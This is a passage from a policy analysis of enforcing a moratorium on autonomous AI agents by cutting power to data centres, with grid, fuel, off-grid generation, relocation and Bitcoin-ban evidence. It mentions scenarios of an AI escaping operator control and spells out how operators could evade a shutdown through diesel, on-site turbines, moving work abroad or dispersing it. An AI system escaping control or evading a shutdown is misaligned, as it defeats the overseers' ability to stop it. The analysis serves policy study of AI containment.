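The curtailment service will not start as planned, because FERC rejected most of the proposal, including the interim service, on 9 October 2026. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The ruling left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). The registry may have survived. Marcellus Drilling News, a gas-industry site, reported that FERC kept two small pieces of the plan (2026, *Strike Two*), and Breslin reported that the tracking of very large users would still change (2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting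 Chicago electricity customers*).

On 16 November, PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals with FERC for connecting large loads to the grid. PJM now wants to study requests from large loads and power stations together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, new capacity and transparent costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

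PJM's experience is a discouraging precedent for a moratorium. It faced an acute shortage, and its plan let states choose which customers to curtail and exempted anyone who brought new supply, but it still failed to win its regulator's approval. A proposal to curtail data centres because of the software they run would have less to do with a grid operator's job of keeping the electricity supply reliable.

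### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Power stations on a grid have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, they briefly produce too much. Their generators speed up, which raises the frequency of the current, and the voltage rises near that customer. Automatic controls then reduce output. If the change is too large or too fast for these controls, other equipment can disconnect to prevent damage, making the disturbance worse.

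Many data centres have already disconnected from the grid at once, by accident. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of short voltage dips. Protective equipment at many data centres detected the dips and switched the sites to backup power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within a minute or two. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid remained stable, but many sites stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

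The lost demand was only about 1.1 per cent of the 135,000 megawatts that PJM forecast for the May 2026 heatwave. The concern is how concentrated such a loss can be. A government could cause a loss of the same size by disconnecting fifteen 100-megawatt sites in one county at the same moment. Disconnecting two of the gigawatt campuses that developers are now planning would cause a larger one.

This hazard limits the speed of a cut, but it doesn't rule one out. Grid operators routinely handle scheduled shutdowns of power stations and factories. If they know the size and time of a reduction in demand, they can lower generation to match. For example, removing 5,000 megawatts in steps of 250, ten minutes apart, would take a little over three hours. Engineers would have to study each area before choosing the step size, and a weak local network might need smaller steps. Reconnection would need the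 same care, since several sites returning at once would suddenly add demand that the power stations had stopped supplying.

A long disconnection would have mixed results for other electricity customers. In a region as short of power as PJM's, disconnecting data centres would make blackouts less likely and might reduce prices. But utilities build lines and substations for data centres and recover the cost over many years. If a site stopped paying for six months, the regulator would have to charge the owner anyway, compensate the utility, or pass the cost on to households.

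### Other users of the same building

Customers who have no connection with AI agents may be the most exposed to a power cut. A commercial data centre can contain a bank's payment system, a hospital's patient records and a city's emergency dispatch software, each in racks that the customer rents or on a cloud provider's servers. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, led to the shutdown of 647 public systems, including postal and identity services. A government order to disconnect a shared site could have similar effects.

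Officials usually protect essential users by exempting them. DOE's May order, for example, exempted backup generation serving critical needs such as hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control and water treatment. Officials can apply such an exemption to a hospital building with its own generator, but they would have more trouble if the hospital's records were on a few servers in a commercial data centre. The utility's customer is the landlord, so the utility may not know the hospital is there. The landlord may not know either if the hospital uses a cloud provider.

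Many important services have copies in a second location and can move there if the first one fails. Cloud providers commonly divide a region into several groups of data centres for this reason. If officials cut off several sites in the same region on the same day, they could shut down both a service's main system and its backup. They would therefore need a list of each site's critical users and their backup locations, and would have to check that those locations were not due to be cut off too.

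An operator might also use these customers as protection. If hosting a hospital's computing saves a building from disconnection, a company has a reason to run covered agents in the same building. An exemption should therefore cover only the hospital's computing and set a deadline for the host to move it.

### A staged cut

A sensible procedure would start with the people who can switch off individual computers and use the grid only if they refused. Suppose the Ontario building draws 100 megawatts, 40 of which power and cool a hall that runs covered agents.

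1. Officials identify the covered work and give the owner, the cloud provider and the AI company a deadline, perhaps of three days. The owner also has to list any hospital, bank or public service in the building. The grid operator receives the planned size and time of the reduction.

2. The companies stop the agents themselves. They save the records of unfinished tasks, so that nobody has to guess later whether a payment went out. If they shut the hall down, the building's demand should fall to about 60 megawatts. Inspectors visit the hall, because the owner could produce the same meter reading by turning off 40 megawatts of something else.

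3. If the companies refuse and the hall has its own supply line, the utility opens that breaker and locks it. Inspectors make sure that the owner cannot feed the hall from the rest of the building.

4. If the hall has no separate line, the utility lowers the building's permitted demand in steps, while officials help essential users to move elsewhere. The owner can end the process at any point by shutting down the hall and admitting inspectors.

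5. The utility disconnects the whole building only after the essential users have left, or if officials decide that the agents are more dangerous than the loss of those services. Before it reconnects the site, the owner installs a separate supply for any hall that will run covered work in future.

This procedure takes days, which is acceptable for a planned suspension but would be too slow for the emergencies that Colgan and colleagues considered, in which an AI system has escaped its operator's control. The company in California could also use the three days' warning to move its agents to another site. Officials could shorten the notice for the agents and keep a longer one for everyone else, but only if the agents were already running in a separate hall.

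At every stage, the order would also have to keep the owner's batteries and generators off, and the utility has no switch for those.

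## Data centres that can run without the grid

Premise 3 requires the sites to depend on the grid. Almost every large data centre can run without it for a while, but a moratorium has to keep covered agents off for months. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how long a site can run after the utility disconnects it. That could be from a few seconds to many years, depending on what the owner has installed.

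### Batteries and diesel

According to Caterpillar's *On-site Power for Data Centers*, enough stored energy for 20 to 25 seconds leaves ample time to start the generators when each generator serves its own group of computers. Some sites have batteries that last several minutes, but the extra time makes no difference to a moratorium.

Diesel generators last much longer. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022), the company's sites store enough fuel for up to 48 hours. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 4.8 million kilowatt-hours in that time. Large generators burn about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, which matches the figure that Western Global, a fuel tank supplier, gives for a two-megawatt unit. The site therefore needs about 1.3 million litres of diesel, or about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

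After two days the owner would need about another 650,000 litres of fuel every day. The larger road tankers in the United States carry 7,500 gallons, or about 28,400 litres, so 23 would have to arrive each day, roughly one an hour. Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, a sponsored article, gives an unloading time of 35 minutes for sites with a central unloading point, which most data centres lack. Sites without one have to wait for smaller trucks to fill the generators' tanks one by one.

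A moratorium would also send many owners to the same fuel suppliers at once. In July 2024, data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts dropped off the Virginia grid. If they had stayed on diesel, they would have needed about 340 tankers a day.

The price of diesel would probably not stop data centres from running without the grid. Michael Thomas, who runs the energy-data company Cleanview, estimates that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year (Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*). At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would earn about $3 million a day and spend just under $1 million a day on diesel at $1.50 a litre.

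The owner could also make the fuel last by running only the most valuable computers. Suppose that covered agents and their cooling use 3 of the site's 100 megawatts. If the owner shut down everything else, the 48-hour reserve would last 1,600 hours, or 67 days. After that, one tanker every 35 hours would be enough. The owner would need to move fuel between tanks and route power from two or three generators to the right computers, but both are modest engineering jobs. At a site with a small share of covered work, ordinary backup equipment could keep the covered agents running through a two-month disconnection, while customers with permitted work lost their service.

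Air permits may not prevent owners from running diesel generators for so long. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has tightened its emission standards for their generators, but the new standard applies only to permit applications received from 1 July 2026, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). That month, a data centre in Sterling ran its backup generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure, while wildfire smoke was already making the air dangerous. When a resident complained, the head of the state's environmental agency replied that it had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" during such an emergency, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. An owner whom the government had disconnected could argue that this was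 an emergency too, so a moratorium law would need to specify that such a disconnection does not count as one.

### Power plants at the data centre

The Sterling site, Vantage VA2, has no grid connection yet, so the utility cannot cut its power. Its power failure occurred in its own gas turbines, which normally run all day. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes eight turbines with a combined capacity of 132 megawatts, fed by a pipeline, and 51 diesel units, most of them for backup. Vantage built the plant because new data centres in the area can wait up to seven years for a connection, and it plans to switch to utility power when it can.

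A co-located data centre also takes power from a plant next door. Under the definition that FERC imposed on PJM, the customer connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission system. But FERC warned that such customers may still rely on the grid when their own generation fails or falls short (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*).

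A co-located site needs the right equipment to keep running after a disconnection. A generator that normally runs in step with the grid needs different controls to run alone. During AI training, the computers' demand can also rise and fall faster than a gas engine can follow. Thomas found that many projects pair their engines with large batteries for this reason. A site that relied on the grid to absorb those swings might have to switch to diesel.

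Sites that start off-grid and connect later could pose the greatest difficulty for a moratorium. Thomas found that this plan is common, with the gas plant becoming the backup supply once the site is connected. The utility's records would show such a site as an ordinary customer, but it could return to its own turbines as long as its pipeline supplied gas.

### How much of this capacity exists

In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 American data centres planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation between them, more than a quarter of all planned US data-centre capacity. Developers had announced 92 per cent of those 90 gigawatts since the start of 2025. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, and another 1.1 were under construction. Developers had permits for 36 per cent of the total, and 60 per cent was still only announced or in early planning.

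In October, Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That implies almost 4 gigawatts in operation, already above the 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts Thomas had expected by the end of the year.

| Site | Own generation (MW) | Status in 2026 | Grid connection |
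|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | 1,498 | Operating | Colossus 1 has one |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 360 | Operating | Expanding |
| Vantage VA2, Virginia | 132 | Operating | None yet |
| Meta Socrates, Ohio | 400 | Under construction at mid-year | None |
| Amazon GW Ranch, Texas | Up to 7,650 | Permitted | None at first |

GW Ranch shows why the announced totals should be treated with caution. Its planned plant alone is nearly twice the size of everything in operation. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, reported that Amazon has a site and an air permit, and intends to move the campus to grid service later.

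Estimates of how much will be built vary widely. Historically, about 30 per cent of proposed gas-fired projects in the United States have started operating, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, 100 gigawatts of proposed capacity would yield 30 gigawatts, close to the 22 to 32 gigawatts of data-centre demand that S&P Global expects co-located plants to serve. The past rate may be too low for this boom, since *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders.

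Most of these projects would still use the grid in some way. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of only 12 projects that would run mainly on on-site power, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. It also reports doubts about their reliability. The Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

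Outages do less harm to training, which can resume from a saved copy, than to inference, where customers lose the service. Agents run on inference, so off-grid power suits them poorly. But a company whose only alternative was to shut its agents down would probably accept some outages.

Premise 3 is stronger outside the United States. Almost 90 per cent of the world's planned on-site gas projects are in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). In the other six G7 countries, diesel is likely to be the main obstacle to a grid cut for the next few years. In the United States, a few gigawatts of data-centre capacity can already run without the grid, which is enough to defeat a moratorium that aims to stop every covered agent.

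### Policies that encourage private supply

The US government wants data centres to bring their own power so that households do not pay for the AI boom. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), promising to "build, bring, or buy" the new supply their data centres need and to pay its full cost. Almost 200 more signatories joined in July, but the pledge is voluntary and energy experts doubt it will do much to protect households (Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*).

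A company can keep the pledge by paying for a power station elsewhere or by building one on its own site, but only the on-site plant could keep a data centre running through a moratorium enforced by cutting off grid power. If the owner of a data centre in Virginia pays for a new power station in Pennsylvania, the electricity still arrives through public lines, so the data centre shuts down once the utility disconnects it and its backup diesel runs out. If the owner builds the same power station on site, the data centre can keep running without the grid.

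Two other parts of the pledge have opposite effects on enforcement. The companies agree to pay for power and infrastructure built for them whether they use it or not, so a long disconnection would cost other customers less. They also agree to make backup generators available during shortages where possible, which gives them another reason to keep those generators ready to run.

In October, FERC mostly rejected a plan that exempted large customers from curtailment if they brought their own capacity. That plan would have done less to weaken a grid cut, because the owners of this capacity could not simply have reserved it for a data centre that had left the grid. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that they would generally have had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years in a row.

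FERC's co-location orders are more of a problem. They require PJM to offer new services, including a fixed amount of firm service and a non-firm service that customers can use whenever the lines have room. A customer that can limit its use of the grid every day is better prepared for a disconnection. Wilson and colleagues report that PJM will end the transmission service of a customer that twice ignores an order to reduce demand. That is a serious penalty for a site that needs the grid, but a site with enough generation of its own would lose only its backup.

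Stronger powers to curtail can also drive customers off the grid. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes the Texas "kill switch" law as a further incentive for data centres to generate their own power, and Thomas suggests that it may have sped up the trend there. Under that law, owners faced interruptions only during power shortages. They would have a much stronger incentive if they could lose power for months because of the software they run, and a long public debate about a moratorium would give them time to order the equipment.

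### Controlling fuel, permits or turbines instead

Governments could respond by controlling what private power plants need. Gas is the most promising target, since more than 80 per cent of the announced on-site generation would use it, according to S&P Global. A data centre can't store much natural gas, and closing a valve on a pipeline branch that serves a single site wouldn't affect other customers. But the site may also have diesel. At Vantage VA2, 40 of the backup generators can together produce 110 megawatts, more than the site's 96 megawatts of computing capacity. At such a site, officials who cut off the gas would still have to stop the diesel.

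Refusing a gas pipeline works better before a site opens. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI that was to run on about 2.5 gigawatts of fuel cells. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a delay of years. Refusing a pipeline, like refusing a grid connection, does not affect agents already running elsewhere.

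Permits have the same weakness. The cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey, which threatens computing capacity it has promised to Microsoft. But xAI has run dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis campus since 2024, some without permits, and the legal battles were continuing in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). To enforce a moratorium through permits, a regulator would need the power to shut a plant down while the case was still in court.

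Governments could also restrict sales of generating equipment. Thomas found that five manufacturers account for 94 per cent of the capacity that developers have permitted or installed, so officials would have few companies to deal with. But restrictions would not affect turbines already on site, and developers have found substitutes, including refurbished engines from Boeing 747s. Trailer-mounted turbines would be especially hard to control. GE Vernova says it can install a 35-megawatt unit in 14 days, and three could replace the grid supply of a 100-megawatt site with access to gas.

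Blocking fuel deliveries could stop a large site running on diesel within days, because police would easily notice 23 tankers a day. They would have more trouble spotting a site that ran only 3 megawatts of agents and needed one delivery every day and a half. They would also have to let fuel through for any hospital or emergency service that still used the building.

Officials can stop more fuel from reaching a site by closing a gas valve or turning back a tanker outside the fence, although this is no longer grid control. The site can still use the fuel already in its tanks unless someone goes in and locks the generators or the owner has already installed a lock. Governments could require sites seeking a new grid connection to install a switch between their generators and computers that the utility can lock, much as Texas requires curtailment equipment. This would extend the utility's control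 past the meter, but not at older sites or those that never apply for a connection.

At data centres that can run without the grid, the government would need inspectors with a right of entry, and it would enforce the moratorium by controlling the site itself. Control over the grid would then add little, because an inspector who can lock a generator can also have the covered servers switched off while leaving a hospital's servers running.

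## Computing that moves abroad or is spread over many small sites

For premise 4 to hold, an owner without enough generators must also be unable to move covered work abroad or spread it over many small sites. Both are easy for someone running a few agents and hard for a service with millions of users, so whether the premise holds depends mainly on the volume of work.

### Where AI computing is located

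Most of the world's AI computing is in one G7 country, the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that researchers can use customs records this way because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. The American share is still rising, and was 78 per cent for compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

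That leaves 18 per cent for all other countries, including the other six G7 members, so the G7's share is between 72 and 90 per cent. The six probably add little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Italy has no major known AI site in operation. In an earlier count from May 2025, Epoch AI described the shares of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

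The Gulf states and others want a larger share of world compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced plans for 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 2.5 in Brazil. These total 20 gigawatts outside the G7, nearly all still unbuilt. The forecast projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have only about 11 per cent of world compute by the end of the decade. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the Emirates alongside the United States as the places where big projects open fastest, so some of this capacity could arrive within a few years.

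These figures are incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI's data on AI chip ownership leave out chips smuggled into China. Customs records show where a chip arrived, but its owner may have moved it since.

US companies own some of the computing that is abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A G7 utility could not cut off power to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, but the US government still has authority over Microsoft itself.

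### How much covered work would fit abroad

None of these sources gives the other six G7 members' share of the world's AI compute, so suppose they host a third of the 18 per cent that is in neither the United States nor China. The G7 would then have 78 per cent of the world's AI compute, and countries outside both the G7 and China would have 12 per cent. The table shows how much of that 12 per cent the covered agents would need if they all left the G7 at once.

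| Covered share of G7 compute | Compute needed (share of world total) | Share of capacity outside the G7 and China |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 65% |
| 50% | 39% | 325% |

In the 3 per cent case, nearly all the agents could probably continue abroad, but at a higher price, because other customers already use most of the computing capacity there and the AI companies would have to outbid them. In the 50 per cent case, most of the agents would have to stop, whatever their owners were willing to pay.

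Growth would ease the shortage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and its capacity to run agents by a factor of 4.6. If capacity outside the G7 and China also grew by a factor of 2.6, the 12 units would become 31 after a year. The 19 new units would be more than twice what the 10 per cent case requires. This estimate is probably too high, because the American share has been rising, which means that capacity in the rest of the world has grown more slowly.

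The calculation leaves out China because American companies are unlikely to send their most valuable weights there, but their customers could still switch to Chinese providers. If the bookkeeping firm in Lyon replaced its Californian agent with one from a Chinese company, its requests would leave the G7 without anyone moving any weights. To prevent this, the moratorium would have to cover the firm's use of an agent as well as where the model runs.

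### Moving requests, chips or buildings

Requests can move abroad fastest. Cloud companies already send traffic to another site when one fails, so a company that runs the same model in two countries could redirect its agents in minutes. If the foreign site lacks the model's weights, copying a terabyte of them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. The greater distance might add a quarter of a second to each step, or 10 seconds to a 40-step task, which doesn't matter for work such as chasing unpaid invoices. The main delay is finding spare chips and signing a contract to rent them, which could take days or weeks.

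Some Chinese companies get around US limits on which AI chips they can buy by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. As AI policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, nobody needs a computer in their own basement to use it. The Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. As of April 2026, US export controls generally permitted remote use.

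Moving the chips themselves takes longer. A 100-megawatt site whose computers draw 83 megawatts holds about 8,300 servers at 10 kilowatts each. With eight chips in each server at $30,000 a chip, the chips alone are worth about $2 billion. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so together they weigh roughly 1,100 tonnes, which a large cargo aircraft could carry in about ten flights. Finding an empty hall with enough power and cooling would be harder, because there are few, and the owner might also need an export licence. The whole job would probably take months.

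Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can cross borders against a government's wishes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One used indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell. The combined estimate was equal in computing power to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's.

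The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Other evidence also suggests large quantities. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

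So some chips would get past an export ban. But the smugglers took years to move 3 per cent of the world's compute, and the 10 per cent case in the table would require moving 7.8 per cent almost at once. If the G7 countries did not ban exports of used chips, owners could move them openly and faster. Tracking devices on the chips could help to enforce a ban.

New buildings are the slowest option. xAI opened the first part of its Memphis site in 2024 after about four months of work, but it used an existing factory, and most large sites take years. Building a replacement abroad would rarely make sense for a temporary moratorium. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, which is more than 5 per cent of its total value and implies a total of around $10 billion. A one-year shutdown would probably cost more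 than a late opening, because the owner would already have paid for chips that were losing value, but few owners would spend billions of dollars on a second site to avoid that loss.

If owners expected governments to keep renewing the moratorium, they would have a reason to build their next site in Abu Dhabi rather than Ohio. If the G7 wants to keep data centres connected to its own utilities, it should therefore set an end date for the moratorium and stick to it.

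### What happened when China cut off Bitcoin miners

No government has yet driven AI agents out of a country by cutting their power, so the closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to compete for rewards by solving a numerical puzzle, and electricity is their main running cost. In May 2021, China's central government called for a crackdown on mining, and provinces then ordered mines to close. In Sichuan, officials told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines within days.

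The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, tracked where the mining went. China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 44 per cent just before the ban.

| Country | Share before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% (May 2021) | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% (April 2021) | 35% | 38% |
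| Kazakhstan | 8% (April 2021) | 18% | 13% |

Much of the equipment left the country. The Financial Times found that 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than 2 million machines out of China by late 2021. But China's recorded share of mining jumped from zero in August to 22 per cent in September, far too fast for miners to have built that much in a month. Cambridge attributed the jump to many miners who had never left, and who had hidden their location at first but later took less trouble to do so. It also reported that the underground miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, the two weaknesses that premises 3 and 4 concern.

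The location data are unreliable. Cambridge gets them from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Only some pools take part, and they identify a miner's country from an internet address, which the miner can disguise. Cambridge warned that disguised addresses had probably made its figures for Germany and Ireland much too high. The reported figure of zero for China is therefore not credible, and the true share that summer is unknown.

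The world's total Bitcoin mining can be estimated roughly without knowing where the miners are, because the network publicly records how fast they solve the puzzles. By Cambridge's estimate, the total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, a drop close to China's whole share before the ban, and took about six months to recover. The crackdown therefore stopped most Chinese mining for a while, until the industry replaced it. A three-month moratorium might have succeeded against Bitcoin mining, but a two-year one would have moved most of it abroad and left a covert remainder at home. In October 2025, four years after the ban, an industry index still put China's share at about 14 per cent, according to Reuters.

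Cryptocurrency miners arriving in Kazakhstan helped push its electricity consumption up by about 8 per cent in 2021, several times the usual growth. The grid operator rationed their power that autumn and cut them off entirely in late January 2022. It could cut off registered miners quickly because it knew where they were. Finding unregistered miners required inspections, and by March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 illegal mines. Kazakhstan's share of world mining fell, but the power cuts explain only part of the decline, because a national internet shutdown during unrest in January also interrupted mining.

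### How AI differs from mining

A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars and needs little more than electricity, a fan and a slow internet connection. An AI server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the newest models come in racks that weigh over a tonne and need liquid cooling. An owner who moves this equipment to an improvised warehouse risks ruining it. This makes a rapid migration of AI hardware, like that of mining machines from China, less likely.

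Customers also make it harder for AI companies to move their computing. A cryptocurrency miner can supply computing to a network anonymously, but an AI company has to persuade banks, hospitals and other businesses to send it confidential data. Many of those customers have contracts or privacy rules that restrict where the data can go. A large bank would probably suspend its AI agents rather than evade a moratorium by running them through an unknown data centre.

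In other respects, AI companies can escape more easily than miners could. Miners had to move their machines because the network rewards only the machines that do the work, and few spare ones were available abroad. An AI company can leave its servers where they are and rent others abroad. AI companies are also less sensitive to electricity prices. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that they should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data centre a year earlier, whereas a miner who paid double would usually lose money.

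Small amounts of AI work should therefore move abroad faster than mining did, and large amounts more slowly.

### Why small sites are enough to run a model

Training a leading model requires far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, while a single group of a few chips can run the finished model. Training needs that many because the model has to learn from trillions of words within a few months. Running it requires only enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce text at a useful rate.

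Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory on the chips, so the weights fit with a little room left for the text the model is processing. A server with eight of the older H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers. Each server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car charging at home.

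The rules for large loads apply to much bigger customers. PJM and FERC both used a threshold of 50 megawatts, which is enough to power 5,000 servers at 10 kilowatts each, or about 4,200 after allowing for cooling and electrical losses at the ratio used earlier. A site just below the threshold could therefore run more than 2,000 copies of a trillion-weight model without counting as a large load.

| Existing threshold | Purpose | Servers before cooling | Copies, at two servers each |
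|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW (Texas) | Curtailment equipment | 7,500 | 3,750 |
| 50 MW (PJM proposal) | Curtailment and registry | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 MW (Maine's vetoed bill) | Construction pause | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 kW (EU) | Annual energy reporting | 50 | 25 |
| 50 kW (Hydro-Québec) | Blockchain tariff | 5 | 2 |

A government could lower the threshold, but that would bring in more customers who have nothing to do with AI. Many supermarkets, schools and workshops draw more than 50 kilowatts. Hydro-Québec can use a threshold that low because its tariff covers only blockchain computing, which inspectors can recognise. For AI, officials would first need a list of the sites that have suitable chips, which they could get more easily from chip sellers than from utilities.

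Covered work can also spread to other sites inside the G7 without anyone hiding it. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI. A developer that lost power at its own sites could rent from this larger pool, in ordinary cloud data centres that also run websites and payrolls. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, equal about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Even if all of them were in the G7 and officials disconnected them, most of the world's capacity would still be available.

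Barnett says that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The two accounts are compatible if "relatively few" means hundreds of sites, which an inspectorate could still manage. But Barnett warns that the absolute number of chips elsewhere also matters, since a small percentage of a very large total can be enough to run a dangerous model.

### Why Barnett would restrict training instead

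*The Closing Window* examines how governments could keep the ability to halt dangerous AI development. It proposes banning training above a set amount of computing and moving all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even the small groups of chips that could run it, which Barnett calls "a substantially harder task than restricting training".

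A moratorium on autonomous deployments begins with that harder task. But if the suspended uses are mostly commercial and only moderately dangerous, a government can tolerate some violations. In the situation that worries Barnett, even one surviving copy of a catastrophically dangerous model might be too many.

Barnett also writes that if rival states did not trust each other's monitoring equipment, they could switch off or unplug their AI chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because it would stop all the useful work those chips were doing. It would also require inspectors to be at the racks, and would not involve the grid operator.

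### Open weights and ordinary computers

Developers release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A government can order a developer to stop distributing the weights but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Running an open model also requires no account with the developer, so the developer cannot cut off a user by closing one.

Closed models give governments more control because the company decides where the weights go, but Barnett considers verifying deletion an unsolved problem. During training, a developer stores the weights on many chips at once and saves intermediate versions, so many copies exist before the model is finished. A company could delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. This matters less for a temporary suspension, because the company expects to use the model again and isn't being asked to delete anything.

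Home computers can already run smaller models. High-end gaming chips have about 32 gigabytes of memory each, so holding a terabyte of weights would take more than 30 of them. If software compresses each weight to half a byte, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, and Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory in 2025. Such a machine produces text slowly and serves only one or a few people, but it could work through a list of unpaid invoices overnight.

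The amount of hardware needed to run a given agent will probably keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These estimates concern training, but the reductions often come from using smaller models, which also need less computing to run. If the computing needed to run an agent fell by even a factor of three each year, a job that takes two servers today would take less than a quarter of one server after two years. If governments wrote a threshold in megawatts into law now, it would cover less and less of what they meant to regulate.

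### Training across several sites

Developers can also train a single model across separate sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results so often that they have to be close together. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then shares only the overall change. In the first tests, in 2023, DiLoCo used eight groups of chips and achieved similar results to ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of 10 billion weights on computers across three continents.

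That model was about a hundredth the size of the largest open ones. Barnett cites several papers from 2026, by leading AI companies and smaller groups, on making such training more efficient and resilient. If these methods work for the largest models, a limit on the size of each site would no longer limit the size of the models developers can train.

Barnett suggests several responses, including a cap on the total memory of any unmonitored group of chips. Internet providers could also look for the large, regular transfers of data the method requires, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

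This matters to the moratorium only indirectly, because training would remain lawful. Agents are easier to disperse than training because each copy of a model answers its own requests without needing to exchange results with the others. An internet provider would therefore see no large transfers. A request from an agent is usually a few pages of text, which is much less data than a minute of video.

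### A few copies and a service for millions

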